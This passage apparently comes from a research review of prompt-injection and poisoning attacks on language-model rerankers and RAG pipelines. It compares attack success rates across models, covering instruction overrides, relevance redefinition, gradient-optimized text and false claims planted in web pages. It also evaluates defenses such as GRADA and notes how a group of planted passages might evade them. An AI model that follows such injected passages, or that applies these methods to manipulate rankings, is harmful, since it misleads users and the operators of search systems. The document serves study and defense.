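Neither attack needs the model's parameters or any trial queries, unlike most edits that mislead cross-encoders. The injected text also doesn't mention the user's question, so an attacker can reuse it in any passage, although the retriever must still return that passage.

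### Success rates in groups of two and four

Yin and colleagues repeated and extended these experiments in 2026. For each combination of model, ranking mode, attack and query set, they ran up to 4,096 trials with two passages (pairwise) or four (setwise and listwise). In each trial, the model first chose a passage before any text was injected. The researchers then added the attack to a passage it had not chosen and ran the model again. The attack succeeded only if that passage became the model's first choice, a much stricter test than counting any rise in rank.

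The table shows success rates on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries, with the injected text at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
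| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |

No model in the table resisted both attacks. In pairwise mode, the attack that redefines relevance rarely succeeded against the two smallest Qwen3 models, but the attack that replaces the task succeeded against them nearly every time. In setwise mode, each attack succeeded in at least 70% of trials against every model.

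Most of the new results are close to the original ones, with average differences below six points in the pairwise and setwise tests. The largest setwise gap was for Qwen3-8B, where redefining relevance succeeded in 84% of the new trials, compared with 62% in the original study. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing set-up are the cause.

The table leaves out task replacement in listwise mode because the original attack text contained an error. A corrected version succeeded in 22% to 93% of trials on the 2019 queries, but it also often made the reranker's output unusable. Llama-3.3-70B gave a usable answer in only 2,919 of 4,096 trials, and its 55% success rate covers only those. If the software keeps the retriever's order when an answer is unusable, as Jacob and colleagues' program did, the planted passage does not move up in the ranking.

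### Model size, position and passage length

Larger models were generally easier to redirect. This may be because a model that is better at following the operator's instructions is also better at following the attacker's. But size doesn't predict a particular model's vulnerability well. In pairwise mode, the attack that redefined relevance succeeded in 75% of trials with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, 3% with the 1.7-billion version and 98% with the 14-billion version. In the Gemma-3 family, the rate was lower at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion.

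A small test on real web pages suggested the opposite. Qian and colleagues took ten search queries, retrieved ten Google results for each and added their attack to the end of the page that the reranker had placed last. They tried 11 wordings of the ranking prompt. Depending on the wording, the page moved an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B. The larger model, Llama-3-70B, was less affected, with averages of 0.8 to 2.3 places. These averages were all well short of the nine places needed to reach the top. Ten queries are too few for firm conclusions, but of the tests in the two studies, this one most resembles an ordinary search with a single attacker.

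An attack's success can depend on where the injected text sits in the passage. Qian and colleagues concluded that attacks work equally well at the start and the end, but in their own results, redefining relevance flipped Qwen3-32B's pairwise choice in 95% of trials when the text came last and 59% when it came first. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 95% to 58%. For most other models, position made little difference in pairwise mode. It mattered more in setwise mode, where text at the end often did 10 to 20 points better. With monoT5, template words worked best at the start, so a defender can't assume that one part of a passage is always the more dangerous.

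Short passages seem to be more vulnerable. Yin and colleagues ran the attacks on four specialized collections and found the highest success rates on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words. Rates were lower on biomedical texts averaging 161 words, and lower still on arguments averaging 292. The suggested reason is that the injected text makes up a smaller share of a long passage. However, scientific abstracts averaging 214 words had lower rates than the longer arguments. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the abstract collection's relevance labels, which have only two levels. The collections also differ in topic and style, and nobody tested the effect of lengthening the same passage.

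If dilution is the cause, chunking could help this kind of attacker. Splitting a long document into short passages would leave less ordinary text around the injected text, as long as the injected text stays whole. But the gradient-tuned documents in Nie and colleagues' tests were less effective when the pipeline chunked them, so the best chunk size may depend on which attack the operator expects.

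### What happens when the reranker sorts 100 passages

Yin and colleagues measured the damage to a whole ranking by having each model rerank the top 100 BM25 results for each query in setwise mode, four passages at a time. They injected the attack into every passage that human assessors had labeled irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged.

Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.7286 to 0.0741 in the worst case, task replacement at the end of the passage. Injections at the end did more damage than injections at the start for 14 of the 15 models, by 0.11 on average. For the twelve models other than Flan-T5 and one tiny Gemma model, the average score over all attacks and positions fell from 0.69 to 0.23. In 47 of the 48 attacked runs with those twelve models, the reranked list was worse than the initial BM25 list, which scored 0.51.

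Qian and colleagues had seen the same collapse with Llama-3-70B, whose score fell from 0.743 to 0.074 on the 2019 queries and from 0.698 to 0.019 on the 2020 queries.

These tests differ from the situation a RAG operator faces because the attacker must know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which Yin and colleagues say is unlikely in practice. With so many altered passages, almost every group of four contains at least one, so a relevant passage has to outrank them repeatedly. An attacker who planted one passage would leave the other 99 as they were, and nDCG@10 would hardly change.

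A rough calculation gives an idea of how far one passage might get. With groups of four, heapsort arranges 100 passages in a tree with five levels, so a passage that starts at the bottom has to win four comparisons to reach the top. If it wins each with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, its chance is

$$p^4$$

That gives 81% for *p* = 0.95, and 24% for *p* = 0.70, about the rate for Qwen3-1.7B. The planted passage only needs to rank in the top *k*, which is easier than ranking first. But the comparisons are probably not independent, since a passage that fails once may be one the model tends to resist. The estimate suggests that a single injected passage could be a serious threat to the more vulnerable models, and someone should test this directly.

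High success rates in small groups also don't always mean a large drop in ranking quality. DBpedia had the highest success rates, but its nDCG@10 fell much less than it did on the TREC queries. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the more capable models, whose scores fall further because they start higher.

### Why does Flan-T5 resist?

Flan-T5 is a version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions. It is an *encoder-decoder* model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Most current language models are *decoder-only* and process text from left to right. The table compares models of similar size. The success rate, calculated from Yin and colleagues' results, is an average over both attacks and both positions in pairwise and setwise mode. The last column shows the worst attacked run.

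| Model | Average attack success | nDCG@10, no attack | nDCG@10, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 3.2% | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.2% | 0.550 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.3% | 0.233 | 0.229 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.3% | 0.695 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 0.622 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.9% | 0.673 | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 0.716 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.9% | 0.737 | 0.096 |

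Gemma-3-1B also looks robust, but only because it barely works as a reranker. It often failed to produce valid output, and its score of 0.233 is less than half that of BM25. Since it doesn't follow the operator's instructions either, an attack has little to disrupt. By contrast, Flan-T5-XL ranks as well as Llama-3.1-8B when there is no attack, and its score falls only from 0.6949 to 0.6910 under one.

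The last row shows Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. This design did not protect it, and it lost more nDCG@10 than any other model in the study.

Yin and colleagues suggest two reasons for Flan-T5's resistance. Reading in both directions may stop the model from giving extra weight to whatever comes last in the prompt. Its early training on filling in missing stretches of text may also have made it good at detecting text that doesn't fit. Both are conjectures, since Flan-T5 differs from the other models in training data, age and architecture, and no experiment varied one of these while holding the others fixed. A simpler possibility is that Flan-T5 is less likely to follow long or unusual instructions.

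Flan-T5's listwise results support this. It never produced a valid ordering in listwise mode, with or without an attack, so its 0% attack success rate there isn't evidence of resistance. The averages in the table exclude listwise mode. To benefit from Flan-T5's resistance, an operator would have to use it for pairwise or setwise ranking, or write a special listwise prompt for it.

Not every encoder-decoder reranker is safe. monoT5 has the same basic architecture as Flan-T5, and Parry and colleagues raised passages in its ranking by adding words from its template. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) used this weakness in an audit exercise. It added three words to a biography that monoT5 normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol" and asked participants to spot the manipulation among the top five results. No one has designed an injection specifically for Flan-T5. The attacks it withstood were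 written for other models, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

### Optimized text

A human moderator can easily notice a plain command. StealthRank and Rank Anything First (RAF) instead search for text that raises an item in a language model's ranking and looks more like part of a product description. Both were first tested on lists of eight or ten products, without a retriever.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, look for a text *y* that minimizes a sum of three terms:

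$$E(y) = \lambda_1 E_{\mathrm{rank}} + \lambda_2 E_{\mathrm{flu}} + \lambda_3 E_{\mathrm{ngram}}$$

E_rank is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with the attacker's product. E_flu is low when the text is fluent. E_ngram is meant to keep out openly promotional words that a filter might catch. The search takes small gradient steps with random noise, then converts the result into words.

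On lists of ten, the promoted product's average rank was 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the model, compared with 5.5 for a random position. But the attack was fragile. In two examples where the product ranked first, changing a single token removed it from the answer.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced RAF in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* and could not reproduce StealthRank's success. They used the same four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and shuffled the products before each of ten runs. StealthRank's average rank ranged from 4.3 to 7.3, with an overall mean of 5.7, which is no better than chance. The two papers share an author, so this isn't a rival group's criticism.

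The reason for the gap is unclear. Xing and colleagues say that the earlier evaluation always put the promoted product last in the input, while Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random. Selection may also have contributed, since the StealthRank paper describes keeping the best-ranked text after each round.

RAF writes its text one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates, then measures how each would affect the ranking and the readability of the text. The weight on readability depends on how predictable the next token is:

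$$w_{\mathrm{read}} = \beta\,\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens would fit. The attack therefore gives the ranking most weight where the text could naturally continue in many ways. With 30 added tokens, the promoted product reached an average rank of 2.4 to 5.3. Dropping the readability goal made the attack less effective, with an average rank of 5.0 on Llama-3.1-8B compared with 3.7 for the full version.

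Both attacks need a model's parameters to compute gradients. RAF's texts for cameras transferred well from Llama-3.1-8B to three other small open models, where the average rank stayed between 3.3 and 3.9. On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, the average rank was 5.8, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected with no attack. There is therefore no sign that RAF worked on GPT-5.1, although Xing and colleagues describe it as partially effective there.

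Plain commands currently look like a larger threat to language-model rerankers than gradient-based attacks. They take almost no effort to write, and they redirected GPT-4.1-mini without access to its parameters. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, three gradient-based attacks (StealthRank, RAF and an older method) left a document in seventh or eighth place. Optimized text is harder for a person to spot than a plain command, but RAF tended to reuse stock phrases for different products, which a search for duplicates could reveal.

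### Pointwise, fine-tuned and reasoning rerankers

Yin and colleagues excluded pointwise rerankers because the two attacks target comparisons between passages. This leaves a large gap, since many rerankers now in development are pointwise. For example, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes a new open pointwise reranker built on a decoder-only model, the architecture that did badly in the other modes.

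The nearest evidence comes from language models used as relevance judges, which also rate one passage at a time. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model rated a passage higher than human assessors had. Injecting an English instruction raised this rate from 22% to 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 54% with Qwen3-32B. (The paper's text gives the starting rates as 19% and 23%.) Adding the query to the passage raised the rate less, to 27% and 38%.

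The language of the instruction affected the two models differently. GPT-OSS-20B mostly did not follow instructions in the seven languages other than English, except for Russian (38%). Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable to Russian (62%) than to English, and even instructions in Irish and Swahili raised its rate somewhat.

Injections can work on a model that sees only one passage, but an inflated rating doesn't guarantee a place in the top *k*. A judge model picks from a few grades, while a pointwise reranker usually sorts passages by the probability of "yes", so the planted passage would still have to outscore its competitors.

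Fine-tuning could make a reranker more or less vulnerable. A model trained only to output relevance scores may lose some of its tendency to follow instructions, and monoT5's reaction to its template words doesn't look like instruction-following. But some newer rerankers are designed to follow instructions. The reranker in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* takes an instruction that defines relevance for the task, and the second attack works by redefining relevance.

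No published injection test of this kind seems to cover reasoning rerankers, which write out an analysis before they rank. The analysis might help a model notice that a passage contains an instruction, but it might also give the attacker another target. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tests a detector against several attacks, including one that adds a ready-made chain of reasoning that concludes in favor of the attacker's item.

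### Can a warning in the prompt or extra training stop it?

An obvious defense is to tell the reranker to ignore any instructions in the passages, but neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested this. *Ranked by Position* (2026) tested a similar fix for position bias, the tendency of a listwise model to favor items in certain positions. It gave the same model five new prompts, worded in different styles, that told it to disregard the order of the list, and they made almost no difference compared with the original prompt. This is only weak evidence about injections, because position bias may come from the way a model processes text, while obeying a planted command is at least the kind of behavior a prompt can influence.

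Removing the injected text before judging a passage looks more promising against plain commands. When Vo and colleagues had a language model clean each passage first, the share of inflated ratings under the English instruction fell from 69% to 25% in one comparison and from 54% to 30% in another.

Qian and colleagues propose two more basic changes but test neither. One is to give trusted instructions a separate channel that passages cannot use, and the other is to fine-tune on examples of their attacks. Fine-tuning on two known attacks might only teach a reranker to recognize their wording, so a fair test would need injections that the model had never seen, written by someone who knew about the training. It would also need to measure ordinary ranking quality, because a poor reranker can easily appear robust, as Gemma-3-1B's scores show.

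## Do injected instructions survive from retriever to answer?

Injected text can reach the answer, but how often it does depends heavily on how the attacker writes it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tested seven attacks against a pipeline with a retriever, a language-model reranker and a generator. A fixed command, the kind that redirects many rerankers when they sort small groups of passages, succeeded in about 14.7% of cases. Text that a language model wrote around the user's query succeeded in about 53.5%. Text built with gradients almost always failed.

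### Why a test on the generator alone can mislead

Many injection studies put the attacked document straight into the generator's context and look at the answer. They skip the retriever and the reranker, so they don't test whether the injected text would cause either one to drop the document.

Some injections never get past the retriever. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction in each of 11 standard search collections. Without extra text to help retrieval, the instruction never reached the top five results for any query they tested, because it had nothing to do with the queries. They also found that some injections worked better once they carried the text that got them retrieved, so assuming that an injection is retrieved can understate the risk as well as overstate it. They did not test a reranker.

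A malicious document can be retrieved without changing the answer. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024), an early end-to-end test, found that attacks designed to raise a document's rank changed the answer only about 40% of the time. Its default pipeline had no reranker.

### Following one product through the pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* used product search, where sellers have an obvious motive to cheat. Its Amazon dataset labels each product as an exact match for a query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The retriever, either BM25 or a BGE bi-encoder (dense retrieval), passed ten products (*n* = 10) to Qwen3-8B, which reranked them as a list. The top five (*k* = 5) went to the generator, also Qwen3-8B, which recommended three.

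The attacker edits a product listing that is already in the collection. For each retriever, the researchers took 200 queries and attacked the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth for each query before any edit. Each attack had 800 targets across all retrievers. The generator reads only the top five products, so it would not have seen these without an attack.

The seven attacks fall into three groups:

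- The *instruction override* adds the same command to every listing. It is the attack by Qian and colleagues that redefines relevance.
- CORE-reason, CORE-review and TAP use a language model to write text for each product and revise it in response to the target system's output. CORE-reason writes an explanation of how to choose a product, CORE-review imitates a customer's review, and TAP searches through many versions of a persuasive instruction.
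- StealthRank, RAF and an older method called STS build their text with gradients.

The study counts an attacked product as *retrieved* if it is in the retriever's top ten, *kept* if the reranker places it in the top five, and *recommended* if its title is among the generator's three choices. A product must pass each stage to reach the next, so the share of attacked products that survive can't rise between stages.

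### The reranker as an amplifier

Before running the whole pipeline, the researchers held retrieval fixed to measure the effect of reranking alone. They attacked the product the retriever ranked tenth, then gave the generator all ten products, either in the retriever's order or after reranking. Reranking raised the average success rate of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points. The ten products were the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from the new order.

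The gradient-built attacks gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the other four. Some of these gains may not come from the injected text. A product in last place can only stay there or move up, so reranking would lift some products even without an attack. The paper gives no figures for unedited products in this test, but the small gain for the gradient-built attacks suggests that this effect is minor.

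Cutting the reranked list to five products lowered the average success rate by 4.6 points, but it was still 11.9 points higher than with no reranker. The override's rate fell by only half a point, because the reranker had usually already moved its products into the top five. TAP's rate fell by 17.0 points, to 5.8 points below its rate without a reranker. The reranker often moved TAP's products up, but not far enough to reach the top five.

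### Success at each stage

For the full test, the researchers re-indexed the collection after each edit and ran every stage. The table shows the results with dense retrieval for the 200 products that started in tenth place. The last two columns, calculated from the first three, show how many of the products that reached a stage also passed it.

| Attack | Retrieved | Kept | Recommended | Kept, of those retrieved | Recommended, of those kept |
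| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction override | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| CORE-review | 95.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| CORE-reason | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% | 73.6% | 81.4% |
| TAP | 87.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 52.3% | 90.1% |
| StealthRank | 79.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 15.4% |
| RAF | 75.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 37.5% |
| STS | 76.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |

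An attack's overall success rate is the product of its rates at the three stages. For CORE-reason and the override, that gives

$$0.985 \times 0.736 \times 0.814 \approx 0.59, \qquad 0.680 \times 0.375 \times 0.686 \approx 0.175$$

The override did worse than CORE-reason at every stage. The gap was largest at the reranker, which kept the overrides it received at about half the rate it kept CORE-reason.

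TAP showed the opposite pattern. The reranker stopped almost half of its retrieved products, but the generator recommended nine out of ten of those that got through. The reranker is the main obstacle to an attack like this, so a stricter cut-off would probably help.

The reranker kept only 5% to 8% of the gradient-built texts it received. Of 200 products per attack, only 13, 8 and 7 reached the generator, so the last column is weak evidence about these three attacks. The paper attributes the low survival to the attacks being optimized for the generator, not the reranker. But the attacks were weak in this setting even without the reranker. When the generator received the ten candidates directly, with the attacked product last, it recommended that product in only 1% to 2% of cases.

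With BM25, the attacks' success rates followed much the same order. CORE-reason succeeded in 48.0% of cases, the override in 12.0% and the gradient-built attacks in 0.5% to 2.5%. On the 55 queries that both samples shared, the choice of retriever consistently affected only CORE-reason, which ended about two places higher with dense retrieval. That difference would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the 14 comparisons the researchers made.

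Starting position mattered more. Averaged over both retrievers, CORE-reason succeeded with 69.5% of the products that began in sixth place, just below the cut-off, and the override succeeded with 29.0%. The gradient-built attacks still succeeded with only 2.5% to 4.5%.

### Text that sways the reranker can hurt retrieval

With dense retrieval held fixed, the reranker kept 73.5% of the overrides, a higher share than for any other attack. The share fell to 25.5% in the full pipeline because the command that worked on the reranker also made the listing harder to retrieve.

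The command is the same for every product and contains nothing about what the shopper wants, so it moves the listing's vector away from the query. It also lowers the BM25 score by adding length without query words. All the targets were in the retriever's top ten before the edit. Afterwards, 68.0% stayed there with dense retrieval and 50.5% with BM25.

These losses are much smaller than those Chang and colleagues found, where the unaided instruction was never retrieved. This is probably because the override sits inside a listing that already matched the query fairly well, while Chang and colleagues planted the instruction as a separate document.

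CORE-reason avoids the conflict because its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its score with the retriever. Averaged over both retrievers, its success rate was 4 points higher in the full pipeline than with retrieval held fixed. No other attack gained more than a fraction of a point.

Lost retrievals explain only about half of the override's drop with dense retrieval. If the reranker had kept 73.5% of the overrides it received, as it did with retrieval fixed, then half of all the attacked products would have reached the generator:

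$$0.680 \times 0.735 \approx 0.50$$

Only 25.5% did. The products that the retriever still returned should have been the better matches, so one might expect the reranker to keep more of them. It most likely kept fewer because of their position in the list.

### The reranker and the generator favor different positions

With retrieval held fixed, the attacked product always entered the reranker's list in the same slot, which was the last slot for products that started in tenth place. In the full pipeline, the retriever decides the slot. To measure the slot's effect, the researchers swapped the products in slots 6 and 10 and left the other eight where they were. They gave each version of the list to the reranker and, separately, directly to the generator.

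The table shows the results for products that had started in tenth place, averaged over both retrievers.

| Attack | Reranker puts it in top 3, from slot 6 | Reranker puts it in top 3, from slot 10 | Generator recommends it, from slot 6 | Generator recommends it, from slot 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction override | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| CORE-review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
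| CORE-reason | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |

The reranker favored attacked products in the last slot, while the generator favored them earlier in the list. The same model did both jobs, so the difference must come from the task and the prompt. The override was the most sensitive to position, and its rate at the reranker more than doubled between slot 6 and slot 10. That difference could easily explain the rest of its drop in the full pipeline.

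The two biases can together help the attacker. A product that barely makes the candidate pool enters the reranker's list in the slot where injected text works best. If the reranker then moves it to the top, it also reaches the generator in a better position for the attack. This may partly explain why reranking amplified the attacks.

The swap compared only two slots, so it doesn't show how either model handles text at the top of the list, where a retriever would put close matches to the query. The late slot had a much weaker effect on the reranker for the gradient-built attacks, from 0 to 3 points, so it does little for text that the reranker wouldn't otherwise tend to move up.

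### Did earlier tests overstate the threat?

The paper concludes that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work, but its own figures are more mixed. The table compares success rates for products that started in tenth place, averaged over both retrievers. In the first column, the generator reads all ten candidates directly, with the attacked product last. This setup is the closest to how earlier studies tested.

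| Attack | Generator alone | Reranker added, retrieval fixed | Full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.7% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.7% | 40.2% |
| StealthRank | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Average | 21.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

TAP's results fit the paper's conclusion well. TAP succeeded 77.5% of the time against the generator alone, close to the roughly 80% reported in earlier work for the strongest attacks, and the full pipeline cut TAP's success rate nearly in half. But both CORE attacks succeeded more often against the full pipeline than against the generator alone, and the average success rate across all seven attacks hardly changed.

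The paper bases its conclusion on comparing the full pipeline with the middle column, which already includes a reranker that the earlier tests lacked. That comparison shows a fall from 30.0% to 22.7%, but for products that started in sixth place, the average was about 33% in both cases. A test that skips the early stages is unreliable for any particular attack, and can either overestimate or underestimate the attack's success.

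### How far the results apply

The small candidate pool probably made the retriever seem to filter more strongly than it would in many systems, although a larger pool would also include more competing candidates.

The study used Qwen3-8B for every stage after retrieval, so it may have understated the threat from overrides. In the small-group listwise tests by Yin and colleagues, the same attack succeeded far less often against Qwen3-8B than against Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-4.1-mini. An override that survives retrieval could therefore succeed much more often against a different reranker. The study also didn't test a cross-encoder, which wouldn't follow a command but might score CORE-reason higher because it repeats the query.

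Product search also differs from answering factual questions because several products can be reasonable recommendations, so the attacker doesn't have to contradict a correct answer that appears in other passages. The study also left out ratings and sales history, which real shops may use to rank products and which a seller can't easily fake in a description.

No attack in the study was optimized against the retriever, reranker and generator together. An attacker who did this might combine the strengths of several existing methods. Chang and colleagues needed access only to the embedding model to build short openings, often about ten tokens long, that got almost any instruction retrieved. They acknowledge that reranking could weaken their attack. Adding one of these openings to an override could get it retrieved, but nobody has tested whether the command would still influence the reranker.

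### Commands and claims

An attacker may not need a command. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied two Claude models that read web pages before recommending restaurants, hotels and tours. In each test, they edited one page and kept the other pages and their order the same. SIREN has no reranking stage, so its results apply only to the last step of the pipeline.

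The promoted business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials of up to 20 attempts each. It never ranked first in 160 runs with unedited pages. When Caville and colleagues replayed the 62 successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time.

Plain claims worked better than commands. In the study, an edit scores 0 if it causes no movement and 1 if it causes a rise of the full length of the list. In the visible text of a page, false claims about a business's ranking averaged 0.96 and commands averaged 0.21. With Claude Sonnet 5, the newer of the two models, commands averaged 0.04, and the model's output sometimes noted that a page contained embedded instructions.

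Claims might also get through retrieval and reranking more easily than commands. A sentence that calls a hotel the best in its city shares words with the query "best hotels", so it should hurt retrieval less than a command does, and a reranker that measures relevance is unlikely to mark it down. The success of the CORE attacks, which read like buying advice and reviews, is consistent with this. A proper test would send commands and claims promoting the same product through the same retriever and reranker.

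## Can a reranker be made to look for poison as well as relevance?

Several recent designs check for signs of poisoning at the reranking stage, and they stop known attacks much better than ordinary rerankers. One of them, GRADA, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 29% to 1%, while an ordinary BGE reranker only cut it to 25%. But researchers have barely tested these designs against attackers who know about them, and some designs also make the system worse at answering ordinary questions.

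### Relevance scores and poison scores

A relevance score f(q, p) estimates how well a passage *p* answers the query *q*. A poison score z(p) estimates how likely an attacker is to have planted *p*. In the invented example about who runs OpenAI, the false passage A had a relevance score of 7.8, higher than all but one of the genuine passages. A poison score therefore has to use something other than relevance to single it out, such as how much the passage resembles the other candidates.

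*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that ordinary reranking can strongly reduce older attacks, but this works only when the planted text looks less relevant than the competing passages.

A system can combine the two scores by subtracting one from the other and ranking by the result:

$$f(q,p) - \lambda\, z(p)$$

The weight λ sets how much a passage's poison score counts against it. A very relevant passage can still get through with a high poison score, and the system always fills its *k* places, even if every candidate looks suspicious. Alternatively, the system can remove every passage whose poison score is above a threshold and rank the rest by relevance. Relevance then can't make up for a high poison score, but a false alarm removes a good passage.

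### How GRADA scores passages

Zheng and colleagues' method, GRADA, assumes that a planted passage is close to the query but not very similar to the genuine passages. In their data, genuine passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, while planted passages had an average similarity of 0.35 to genuine ones.

The method treats each retrieved passage as a point in a graph and links similar passages. In its strongest version, the link between passages *i* and *j* has the weight

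$$w_{ij} = \max\big(\mathrm{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q) + \mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\; 0\big)$$

The link between the two passages becomes weaker the more closely they match the query. Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.4 after comparing values on Natural Questions, one of their test datasets.

GRADA then scores the passages in the style of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. All *N* passages start with an equal score, and the method repeats this update until the scores settle:

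$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} w_{jm}}\, s_j$$

With *d* = 0.85, each passage distributes 85% of its score among the passages linked to it, in proportion to the weights. A passage with strong links to high-scoring passages therefore gets a high score.

In this example with invented similarities, the system keeps three of four candidate passages. Two are genuine passages about Sam Altman, one is a genuine news item about OpenAI's board, and one is a planted passage that opens with the question and names Tim Cook. The Altman passages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the news item and 0.6 to the planted passage. The planted passage and the news item have a similarity of 0.3.

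| Passage | Similarity to query | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, first passage | 0.6 | 0.284 | 0.283 |
| Altman, second passage | 0.6 | 0.284 | 0.283 |
| News about the board | 0.3 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| Planted | 0.9 | 0.230 | 0.038 |

Without the penalty, the planted passage has stronger links than the news item, so the system drops the news item. With the penalty, the link between the planted passage and either Altman passage falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0. The planted passage also loses its link to the news item, so it receives nothing from the other passages and the system drops it.

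### How GRADA compares with an ordinary reranker

Zheng and colleagues compared GRADA with a BGE reranker on 100 questions from each of three datasets, again with one planted document per question and five of ten candidates kept. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The injection attack places an instruction to the generator after the question, such as to include a harmful link. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one when there is no attack.

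| Measure | Dataset | No reranker | BGE | GRADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG success | Natural Questions | 29.3% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 42.0% | 37.3% | 5.0% |
| | MS MARCO | 24.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Injection success | Natural Questions | 95.7% | 36.0% | 1.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 99.0% | 87.3% | 25.0% |
| | MS MARCO | 80.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy without attack | Natural Questions | 58.7% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
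| | HotpotQA | 60.7% | 62.7% | 51.0% |
| | MS MARCO | 65.0% | 70.3% | 65.0% |

The BGE reranker did much better against the injection attack than against PoisonedRAG, except on HotpotQA. This makes sense, because an instruction to the generator doesn't answer the question, while PoisonedRAG's false text does.

On Natural Questions, BGE left PoisonedRAG's planted document among the final five every time, so its small effect on that attack can't come from filtering. The effect probably comes from better genuine passages in the other places, or from the new order. In a separate test, moving the planted document to the middle of the context lowered the attack's average success rate from 54% to 50%. GRADA, by contrast, left only 13% of planted documents in the context.

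GRADA is also fast, adding about 0.05 seconds per question. Its main drawback is lower accuracy on questions that need facts from several articles. With GPT-4o, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about 10 points. With Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 60% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 55% on Natural Questions.

The scoring rule helps explain the loss, since similarity to the query only weakens a passage's links. GRADA favors the most typical of the ten candidates over those that best answer the question. A HotpotQA question might compare two buildings and need an article on each. If most candidates are about one building, the only article on the other may have weak links and drop out.

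All four attacks in the study predate GRADA, so none was designed to evade it. Qian's SilentRetrieval would be a natural attack to test because it edits a genuine passage. In the example above, a planted passage would get links as strong as those between the Altman passages if it were as similar to the query and to those passages as they are to each other.

### When planted passages resemble one another

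GRADA assumes that most of the candidates are genuine. When Zheng and colleagues planted five of the ten candidates, the strongest version of GRADA still lowered the attack's success rate by 27%. A version that only compared passage vectors did little better than no defense.

The strongest version of GRADA filtered out 38% of the planted documents in that test. If this is the share missing from the final five, GRADA did worse than chance, because picking five of the ten documents at random would remove half of the planted ones on average. It still did better than the undefended system, where planted documents would probably have filled all five places.

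The scoring rule suggests that an attacker may not need anything close to half of the candidates. Take a group *C* of passages that have links with one another but none with the rest. The group passes all its score around internally, so its total S must satisfy

$$S = (1-d)\frac{|C|}{N} + d\,S, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

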